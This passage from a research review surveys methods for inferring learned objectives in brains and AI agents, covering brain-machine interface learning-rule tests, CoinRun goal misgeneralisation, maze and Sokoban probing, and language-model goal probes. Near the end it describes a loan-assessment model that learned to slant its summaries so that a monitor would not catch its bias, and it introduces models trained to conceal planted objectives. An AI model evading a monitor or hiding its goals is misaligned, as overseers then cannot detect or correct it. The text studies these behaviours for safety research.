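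Some activity does rule out a shared objective. Suppose one neuron tends to copy its neighbour, while the neighbour tends to do the opposite of the first. Under the assumptions of Chalk and colleagues, no single reward makes both neurons optimal, because it would have to favour both agreement and disagreement between them. A separate reward for each neuron would explain their activity. *What Should a Neuron Aim For?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) shows that useful networks can be built from neurons that each learn from their own objective, such as carrying information about the correct answer that their neighbours don't already carry. These networks recognise handwritten digits about as well as networks trained with backpropagation.

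If a circuit serves two functions at once, the inferred reward combines them, and a recording made under one set of conditions may not be enough to separate them. A circuit may also switch between functions. *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference* describes two ways to encode a stimulus, one that lets the brain reconstruct it and one that keeps only what the brain needs to draw a conclusion about its surroundings, and suggests that the same sensory system might use each at different times. The 20 V1 neurons that scored about 0 could also serve another objective, or they could be useful to the population in a way that scoring each neuron separately misses.

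In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) reconstruct how an animal turns what it senses into decisions, without assuming that its behaviour is optimal for any objective. They have applied this method to rats and mice. It does not identify a reward that could be used to predict what the animal would do after adapting to a new situation.

Such predictions are also the best available check on an inferred objective. If the reward inferred under one set of conditions correctly predicts the activity under another, it is much less likely to reflect an accident of wiring. But real circuits may adapt only partly, and then even the right reward would predict the final activity badly. Chalk and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the activity changes in the direction that would increase the inferred objective. This requires recordings made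 while the circuit is still adapting.

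## Experiments on animals while they learn

In the one-weight example, training on squared error and training on absolute error produced the same network by different paths. An experimenter who records an animal while it learns, or changes its training partway through, can therefore test explanations that fit recordings from trained animals equally well. The learning rule also affects the path, so the clearest experiments hold either the objective or the rule fixed and test the other.

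### Training time as evidence

In *Curriculum Learning as a Tool to Uncover Learning Principles in the Brain*, Kepple, Engelken and Rajan (2022) trained recurrent networks with the same learning rule, backpropagation, but with one of two objectives. The networks learned a simulated task in which a mouse runs down a corridor, sees cues on its left and right, and earns a reward for turning towards the side with more cues. The "target-based" objective penalised only wrong outputs. The "representational" objective also penalised a network if a weighted sum of its activity did not match the running difference between the numbers of left and right cues.

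Standard analyses of the trained networks didn't distinguish between the two objectives. In every network, two directions accounted for at least 90% of the variance in activity, and activity along the main direction closely followed the difference in cues, even in the networks trained only on their output.

The networks' training time was more informative. Laboratories usually train animals in stages, and Kepple and colleagues tried several ways of staging the training. The table gives the median number of weight updates a network needed, with a limit of 500. The delayed task had a shorter cue period, followed by a pause before the decision.

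| Task and training schedule | Target-based | Representational |
|---|---|---|
| Counting task, full difficulty from the start | 325 | 200 |
| Counting task, cue period lengthened in stages | 190 | No significant gain |
| Counting task, lopsided trials first | 134 | No significant gain |
| Delayed task, full difficulty from the start | Not learned | Not learned |
| Delayed task, delay lengthened in stages | 154 | 150 |
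| Delayed task, lopsided trials first | No benefit | 226 |

When training started with lopsided trials, in which one side had many more cues, only the target-based networks benefited on one task and only the representational networks on the other. With about 20 networks per training schedule, a simple classifier identified the objective from differences like these over 90% of the time. A similar classifier failed when it used features of the trained networks' activity instead.

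This is good evidence that learning can reveal an objective when a few summary statistics from a snapshot don't. The method would be harder to apply to mice, because their learning rule is unknown and a different rule could also change which schedules help. Individual mice probably also vary more than networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Still, the data would be easy to collect because laboratories already train animals in stages, though Kepple and colleagues note that almost nobody publishes how long different schedules take.

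An experimenter can sometimes calculate in advance which change to a task would be most informative. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) does this for experiments testing whether early visual neurons encode only the evidence in an image or combine it with what the animal expects to see. Kuo and Walker propose training an animal in two contexts, each with its own common orientations, and comparing responses to the same image in both. The contexts must differ enough to change the animal's expectations but still share enough images to compare. Kuo and Walker derive a measure for finding the best compromise, and show that existing experiments with a single context can't distinguish the two possibilities. Their work concerns neural codes, but an experimenter could choose a training schedule in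 the same way to distinguish two objectives.

### A task with a known gradient

Nobody knows exactly how each neuron in a monkey's motor cortex affects the movement of its arm. With a *brain–machine interface*, the monkey instead uses the activity of recorded neurons to move a cursor on a screen, and the experimenter chooses the *decoder*, the map from neural activity to cursor movement. The experimenter therefore knows which change in activity would reduce the cursor's error fastest, and can alter the decoder to make the monkey learn again.

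Suppose two neurons with activity h₁ and h₂ control the cursor, whose distance to the right is 2h₁ + h₂. The most efficient way to move it right is to increase the two activities in the ratio 2 to 1, which is the direction of the true gradient. Now suppose the experimenter has just switched to this decoder from an old one, h₁ + 2h₂. A monkey that still relied on the old decoder would increase the activities in the ratio 1 to 2. The cursor would still move right, by 4 units instead of 5 for a change of the same overall size, so the monkey would still learn.

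*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) uses this bias to distinguish two kinds of learning rule. A supervised rule uses the direction of the error, such as "too far left", and needs an internal model of the decoder to work out how each neuron's activity should change. Just after the decoder is switched, that model is bound to be wrong. A reward-based rule needs no such model. Each neuron's activity fluctuates at random, and when a fluctuation coincides with more reward than usual, the neuron's connections change to make that fluctuation more likely. Averaged over many trials, these changes follow the true gradient, provided the fluctuations are independent and equally large in every neuron.

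In a recurrent network, a change in one connection alters the whole course of activity that follows. Portes and colleagues therefore look at the "flow field", which gives the direction in which activity moves next from any state. Their test has three steps:

1. Fit a matrix A that predicts the activity h at each time step from the activity one step earlier, once for a block of trials before learning and once for a block after it. The observed change in the flow at h is (A_late − A_early)h.
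2. Use trials from the middle of learning to predict the change in the connections under each rule. The supervised prediction is the sum of Mεhᵀ over all recorded moments, where M is the internal model and ε is the cursor's error. For the reward-based prediction, replace M with ΣWᵀ, where W is the decoder and Σ is the covariance of the neurons' random fluctuations. Multiplying either sum by h gives the predicted change in the flow.
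3. At each recorded state, calculate the cosine of the angle between the observed and predicted changes, and average over the states. The rule with the higher average is the more likely one.

If the two neurons' activity changed in the ratio 1 to 2, the cosine would be 1 for the supervised rule and 0.8 for the reward-based one. The test doesn't require measuring connections between neurons. It also doesn't require examples labelled with the correct rule, which the classifiers of Nayebi and colleagues needed.

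In the main simulations, a network of 50 units learned to move a cursor to one of four targets. Portes and colleagues then switched the decoder and retrained one copy of the network with each rule, using 1,500 trials for the supervised rule and 15,000 for the slower, reward-based one. The test identified the correct rule as long as the internal model differed enough from the new decoder. An experimenter wouldn't know a monkey's internal model, but in the simulations the test also worked with an estimate of the model based on activity and cursor movements under the old decoder. The test could still recognise the supervised rule when the decoder read only some of the units in a network of 200.

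### When the test fails

The test failed under several conditions, which affected the two rules differently:

| Condition | Network trained with supervised rule | Network trained with reward-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model very close to the decoder | Hard to identify | Hard to identify |
| Strong feedback from the cursor into the network | Identified | Misidentified |
| Random fluctuations in only a few directions | Not reliably identified | Identified |

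Learning can bring the internal model close to the decoder. When Portes and colleagues let the model improve during training, they could identify the supervised rule early on but not later. So a monkey whose activity follows the true gradient may be learning from reward or may have a very accurate internal model. The first few trials after a switch to a new decoder should be the most informative, because the monkey has had little time to learn it.

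Fluctuations that differ between neurons can make a reward-based rule look like a supervised one. In the two-neuron example, suppose the fluctuations have variances of 0.4 and 1.6 and a covariance of 0.2. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the true gradient, (2, 1), gives (1, 2), which is the change expected from a monkey that relies on the old decoder. This is the metric problem again, with the fluctuations setting the metric. Measuring the fluctuations would reveal that the two rules predict the same change, but it wouldn't show which rule the monkey uses.

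Both rules reduce the same error, so the test assumes the objective. If a monkey were also trying to save effort, its neural activity would change in ways that neither rule predicts. Portes and colleagues mention other obstacles in real brains. There are many more possible learning rules, and the motor cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia may all learn at once.

*Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain-machine interfaces*, a conference abstract by Pereira da Silva, Alevi and colleagues (2025), compared several learning algorithms with recordings from monkeys. The recorded activity had about 100 dimensions and the cursor only two, so activity can change along most dimensions without moving the cursor. In the two-neuron example, raising h₁ by 1 and lowering h₂ by 2 leaves 2h₁ + h₂ unchanged. Algorithms that move the cursor equally well can differ in these changes, which behaviour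 alone would not show.

The researchers trained networks with gradient descent, with feedback alignment based on an internal model, and with reward. They combined each rule with different strategies, including "re-aiming", in which the animal keeps its old patterns of activity but aims at a different point. All the algorithms could learn the task. The researchers then used regression to compare the changes in the networks with those in the monkeys. The results suggested a combination of algorithms, some with an internal model and some without, but part of the change in the monkeys matched none of the algorithms tested.

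That is evidence against any one of these algorithms being the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that monkeys combine them, because a regression can assign weight to several candidates when the true algorithm is not among them.

### A Hebbian rule from firing rates

In *Inferring learning rules from distributions of firing rates in cortical neurons* (2015), Sukbin Lim and colleagues inferred a learning rule from neural recordings without assuming any objective. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that saw 125 new and 125 familiar images per session. Most neurons responded less on average to familiar images than to new ones, but their strongest response to a familiar image was greater than their strongest response to a new one.

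The familiar images were different from the new ones, so nobody had recorded responses to the same image before and after learning. The method therefore assumes that, before learning, the familiar images produced the same distribution of firing rates as the new images, and that learning did not change the ranking of the rates. Nicolas Brunel, the paper's last author, lists both assumptions in the slides *Dynamics of neural networks with learning rules inferred from data*.

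Suppose five neurons fire at 2, 4, 6, 10 and 30 spikes per second for a new image, and at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 for a familiar one. If the neurons keep the same ranking, the one that fired at 2 slowed to 1, the one that fired at 10 didn't change, and the one that fired at 30 sped up to 40. Lim and colleagues converted such changes in firing into changes in the neurons' input, which they attributed to the connections between excitatory neurons. They inferred a rule in which connections weaken when the receiving neuron fires slowly and strengthen when it fires fast.

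Senn and Sacramento (2015), in *Backward reasoning the formation rules*, explain that inhibitory connections adjusting to keep each neuron's rate near a fixed level can't have played the main part here, because the most active neurons became even more active. The data don't show how the change depends on the sending neuron, and Brunel derives only two constraints on this dependence. The data also don't show whether the threshold between weakening and strengthening moves during learning, because the experiment included no images of intermediate familiarity.

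The inferred rule also fits more than one objective. It resembles a rule Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed in 1982, which involves no teacher or error signal. But Senn and Sacramento point out that the same rule would correct prediction errors if the threshold tracked a prediction of the neuron's firing made in its dendrites. A result from Brunel would fit a third objective, memory capacity. A network with the inferred rule can store about 0.6 patterns for every connection a neuron receives, compared with about 0.8 for the best rule of the same general form.

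### Objectives of individual mice

Mice learn a simple two-choice task in different ways, even when experimenters train them alike. *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making* (Geadah and Pillow, 2025) uses each mouse's choices during learning to infer the slope of the objective that its learning increases. The formula for the slope includes standard reinforcement-learning updates as special cases, with adjustable terms for departures from them. A mixture of these updates, with added terms for forgetting, described the mice's learning better than the standard updates alone.

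The result suggests that a single textbook update is not the full explanation, but it doesn't establish what belongs to the objective. Suppose a mouse's tendency to choose left has strength w and fades by w/100 on every trial. The fading could be a limitation of memory, or it could equally result from an objective that includes a penalty of w²/200, whose slope is w/100. Both explanations predict the same choices, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour during learning.

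### Teaching signals in dendrites

A supervised rule requires a separate instruction for each neuron, so another way to test for such a rule is to look for these instructions. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues did this in mice at MIT and published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. According to MIT, they connected eight to ten neurons to a display that the mouse could see. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and the others less active. Mice learned to do this within a week.

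The researchers recorded activity every day in the neurons' cell bodies and in their dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives much of its input. During learning, the dendrites of neurons that had to become more active and those of neurons that had to become less active received opposite signals. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn.

Opposite signals arriving at the dendrites are hard to explain with a single signal broadcast to all the neurons, so the experiment counts against the view that this kind of learning relies only on such a broadcast. Opposite changes in the neurons' firing would have been much weaker evidence, because a reward-based rule can produce them too. Under the rule that Portes and colleagues simulated, every neuron receives the same reward signal but combines it with its own random fluctuations.

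The study doesn't show how the brain computes the signals. Backpropagation would send the two groups opposite signals, but so would feedback alignment or any other method that gets the signs right. Suppressing activity in dendrites might also disrupt more than the teaching signals. Scheib, Newman and colleagues found in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* that dendrites and cell bodies differed in how they encoded sensory cues and movements as well as corrective signals.

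A teaching signal would be an unusually direct clue to an unknown objective, because it would show which neurons should become more active to improve performance on that objective. But Francioni explains that the team could look for these signals only because they knew which neurons had to become more active. They knew this because they had designed the task. To use the method on an unknown objective, researchers would first need another way to recognise a teaching signal.

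### What dopamine reports

Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, and many neuroscientists think it carries a *reward prediction error*. In the notation of the earlier sections, this is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the step from s to s′ and V is the animal's own estimate of each state's value. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected. The animal uses it to correct its values, and so learns to look ahead from a cue to the reward that follows.

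In 2022, Jeong and others proposed a rival theory, ANCCR, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find which earlier event caused it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that, under ANCCR, dopamine conveys a causal association instead of a prediction error, and the memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

The theories predict different results when an experimenter adds extra rewards. Suppose a tone precedes each of 20 rewards, and the experimenter adds 20 more without the tone. If the animal learns by looking back from each reward, its association between tone and reward should weaken, because the tone now precedes only half the rewards. It should weaken equally whether the extra rewards come without warning or after a flash of light. Qian and others found that the association weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning, which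 they took as evidence that the animals learn by looking forward.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this conclusion premature, because animals can come to treat two cues as equivalent if both precede the same reward. An animal that treated the tone and the light this way would find that a cue still preceded every reward, which would protect the association. Without the light, a cue would precede only half of the rewards. So Qian's result rules out a retrospective learner that keeps all cues separate, but not one that generalises between them. The reply would be more convincing if researchers measured how much the animals in this task generalise.

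Another experiment poses a problem for the standard prediction-error models. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much animals learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. An animal rewarded every ten minutes should therefore learn as much in an hour, from six rewards, as one rewarded every minute learns from 60. The total training time needed stayed the same over a 20-fold range in the number of experiences, and both behaviour and dopamine followed this rule.

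Standard models that ignore the time between trials cannot explain this. A version in which long waits make the background less valuable also failed to produce the exact proportion, which follows directly if animals learn by looking back from each reward. But the prediction-error theory could still fit the result if its learning rate depended on the time between rewards. The result is therefore stronger evidence against particular models than against prediction errors in general. A modified model would be more convincing if it also predicted something new.

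Some researchers treat dopamine as the reward itself. Markowitz and others recorded dopamine in mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards, and found that a simulated agent given the dopamine signal as its reward reproduced the order of the mice's movements. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same data to infer a reward from 159 sequences of movements and compares it with the recorded dopamine.

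Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that dopamine is the reward rather than a prediction error. The prediction error δ is a shaped version of the reward r, with V as the potential, so both have the same best policy while V stays fixed. To tell them apart, an experimenter could deliver a reward that the animal fully expects. A reward signal should respond to it as strongly as to an unexpected reward, while a prediction error should be close to zero.

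## Agents trained on a known reward or task

When researchers know the reward an agent was trained on, they can compare it with the agent's behavior after training and with what they can infer from its activations alone.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that competently pursues something other than its reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent's skills carry over to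 the new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have got more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The reward was the same in all these cases, and only the placement of the coins differed.

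The learned goal need not match the reward exactly, even in training. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because picking them up gave it more frequent feedback than opening chests.

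The CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different things. The critic gave the highest values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference in 950 test images. Someone inferring the reward from these values would wrongly conclude that it was for reaching the wall at the end of the level, when it was for getting the coin. To find out whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The actor had therefore learned to move right, so the critic's values would also have given the wrong answer about the agent's behaviour.

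Researchers are now trying to predict such outcomes from an agent's training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes what an agent does in new situations.

### A maze network and its cheese

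*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that Langosco's group had trained to control a mouse in a maze. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

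In about 5,000 test mazes, the mouse had to choose between the two, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, as if the mouse pursued cheese because it saw it nearby. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

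About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. This is not surprising, because the cheese is visible in the image the network receives. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network has learned a model of something only if an equally simple function of its input would not have revealed the same thing. A filter for cheese-coloured pixels might do as well as these channels, so we learn little about the network from the decoding alone.

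Interventions were more informative. Mini and colleagues overwrote the 11 channels with activations from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a position they chose, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze.

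Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the agent moved, and it worked better for squares near the path to the top-right corner. On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step along the path to a chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving real cheese to the square worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

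Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting the network's goal, but the edit may have changed something more like a belief. A person who wrongly thinks a restaurant has moved will walk to a different street, but their goal is still to eat there. Another of their edits has the same ambiguity. They recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was choosing its moves. The mouse sought the cheese much less, and the effect was often the same as hiding the cheese from the network. If the difference represented the strength of a goal to reach cheese, one would expect adding it to make the mouse seek the cheese more, but it did not.

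The channels are also some evidence about the training reward. The cheese moved within its block during training, so tracking it was useful. But a network penalized for touching cheese would also need to track it, so tracking doesn't show whether the reward was positive or negative.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so doing well requires thinking ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent was a recurrent network with three layers that performed three rounds of computation before each move. It was not given a model of what its moves would do.

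The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations at the square's own position in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, which is the comparison Li and colleagues ask for. The predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

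To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for the move into the long route to the activations at that route's first square. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size taken from random probes.

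| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent has a plan and follows it, but it doesn't reveal the agent's reward. The probes were trained on the agent's later actions, so even a perfect probe would only predict its behaviour, and many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, an agent that earns a discounted reward for finishing a level and an agent that loses a point for every step it takes should both look for the shortest solution.

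Successful interventions also changed the agent's plan without changing its goal, since an edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level. A mesa-objective, in Hubinger's sense, would be the criterion by which the agent scores its options. The Sokoban agent seems to search, working forward from boxes and backward from targets, and it sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. The probes decode these routes, but not whatever leads the agent to prefer one to another.

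### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The known objective here is the task in the prompt, which is different from the objectives the model was trained on.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and always reached the goal. One would expect an agent pursuing the stated goal to behave this way.

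The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, though it made few wrong moves and some would have gone that way by chance. A test with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, gives clearer evidence. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of these runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on identical grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

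Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the detour comes from its training rather than from the task in the prompt. Langosco's agent also collected useless keys, but because of a reward in the same game. One couldn't tell from the behaviour alone which of these histories an agent had.

Next, the researchers trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the activations at the end of the prompt. A small neural network was right for about 70% of squares, and a linear probe for at most about 39%. The decoded maps were blurry, placing the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but often missing walls. The probes show that a rough copy of the map is present in the activations when the model begins to reason. By Li's test, the model hasn't learned this map, because the prompt describes the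 map explicitly.

The decoded grid still helps explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, but a good share of the errors may come from representing the grid inaccurately rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

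After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The best probe got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model seems to start with a rough map and a vague long-term plan, and to end with a more definite next move. Arghal and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, so the evidence that the model uses the information the probes decode is much weaker than for the Sokoban agent.

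Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also inferred what the same model values. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 3,194 of its decisions, treating the value of each state as a weighted sum of the model's activations. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of new moves using activations from before the model's reasoning and 45.2% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The method worked considerably better when they fitted it to the moves of a perfect planner, so the activations contained more information about what an ideal agent would need than about what this agent seemed to prefer.

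In three examples the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action rather than from missing information. That is plausible, but when the inferred values predict fewer than half of the moves, part of the apparent failure may come from errors in estimating those values.

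The model was also forced to choose a move at many points during its reasoning. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through, often hundreds of tokens before a decision appeared in the text. Pasting in reasoning from another decision redirected the move, while editing the activations had little effect.

### Goals inside a predictor

A goal that a probe reads from a network's activity may be that of another agent whose behaviour the network learned to predict. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks on recordings of agents that visited coloured places in a set order. The networks had to predict each agent's next action and, as a secondary objective, its next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels.

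A linear probe could nevertheless predict the recorded agent's destination, and its predictions became more confident as the agent moved. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a separate controller for each destination, a matrix that modifies the network's activations at every step. Switching on a controller made the network produce actions that took it to that destination, instead of only predicting another agent's actions. By switching controllers in the right order, the researchers got the network to complete longer sequences than any in its training. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, whereas the probe also worked well in the last layers, so the layers where a goal is easiest to read may not be the best ones for changing it.

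This network was trained without any reward, and the goals in its activations were those of the agents it had learned to predict. Someone who had only the activations might wrongly conclude that the network had been rewarded for reaching blue squares. The same mistake is possible with language models, which learn from text written by people with their own goals.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a language model that writes code. They asked it for programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. In 122 of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text, they found a signal for the step the model was about to write. When they inserted this signal into a separate run, the model could describe the step in words. If the signal was taken three tokens before the model began to write the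 step, the description matched the step in over 90% of cases. When they inserted the signal into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model wrote the same operation there in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

The signal therefore represents what to do, but not how to do it. But blocking these 122 attention heads from reading the text hardly affected the model's programs, and the researchers had to block 250 heads to make the programs much worse. They propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the code so far, rather than keeping the whole goal in its activations as it writes. If so, a snapshot of the activations shows only the current step, and the rest of the goal is in the prompt.

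### Whether there is one goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard, whose probes could not distinguish two tasks, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If many mechanisms can serve the same goal, a probe that detects the goal in one system may miss it in another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a universal goal detector, but less so for a researcher who studies one system at a time, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network.

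They also argue that a goal depends partly on the world. Imagine a mouse that has learned to look for yellow things because the yellow things around it are cheese. It seeks cheese without representing cheese, so its internal states don't fully determine its goal. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, "seeks yellow" and "seeks lines" had described the agent equally well only because everything yellow in its world was a line. For such cases, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, a distinction borrowed from linguistics and logic.

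A third difficulty is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or to stop being hungry. Each description can be made more specific, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to say which is correct. An experimenter can test some descriptions, for example by swapping the cheese for bread. Others will always be untested, so the goal is at best partially identifiable.

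Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, but they would rather observe agents in realistic simulations. That is a behavioural test, and an agent whose goal affects its behaviour only outside the simulated situations would pass it.

Much of this debate goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and his *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires. For example, a person can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal to the extent that such predictions succeed. If two sets of beliefs and desires predict equally well, there may be no further fact about which one is right.

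Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, and how likely if it were a "device" that simply follows some rule. In a small grid, an agent that walked to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised one route, and behaved randomly once moved off it, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill. However, someone has to supply the list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

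Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also adopt Dennett's stance. They note that someone who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often guess the third. Biologists can assume that an animal wants to eat and to avoid being eaten, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same actions. Knowing the training objective doesn't help much. Smith and colleagues consider "reduce training loss" a possible drive, but they don't expect a model to think in those terms, just as animals don't think about their genetic fitness.

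A model's beliefs can also change with its prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. When they gave it less plausible characters to play, Gemini stopped almost as soon as they asked.

Even people's beliefs have no exact content. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A good description of a system may also correspond to nothing inside it. A chess program that searches through moves may often play a certain kind of attack though no component represents that attack. Smith and colleagues call such regularities "tacit". A probe could fail to find a tacit goal even though attributing the goal to the system predicts its behaviour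 well.

### What interventions can settle

On Dennett's view, attributing a goal to a system has to help predict what the system would do in situations that haven't occurred. Interventions create such situations, so they remain useful even if there is no single true description of the system's goal. When the CoinRun agent faced an ordinary wall, "runs right" and "runs to the wall" predicted the same behavior. Testing the agent with a wall it could pass through ruled out one of these descriptions.

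Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to deceive the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing this way. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. To test this, they would vary what the model has reason to believe. For example, if the model were convinced that there was no monitor and still slanted its summaries without ever mentioning nationality, that would suggest a habit.

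A similar experiment could help determine whether the edits to the maze network changed a belief or a goal. Suppose a network has learned to approach cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others. An edit to its belief about the cheese's location should affect its behaviour in both kinds of maze. An edit to its goal should turn approach into avoidance without changing that belief. The test requires a network that uses the cheese's location for more than one purpose, which may be why the results of Mini and colleagues are so hard to interpret.

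No intervention on the finished CoinRun agent could show that it was rewarded for reaching the coin rather than the place where the coin always lay in training. If the engineers had given the 10 points for reaching that place, and still ended the level there, the same random numbers would have produced identical training episodes and identical final weights. If the coin is elsewhere in some training levels, the two rewards give different feedback and can produce different agents.

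## Language models with planted or known objectives

Researchers test methods for identifying a language model's learned objectives by planting an objective in a model, training the model to conceal it, and giving the model to investigators who don't know what the objective is.

### A model that seeks its grader's approval

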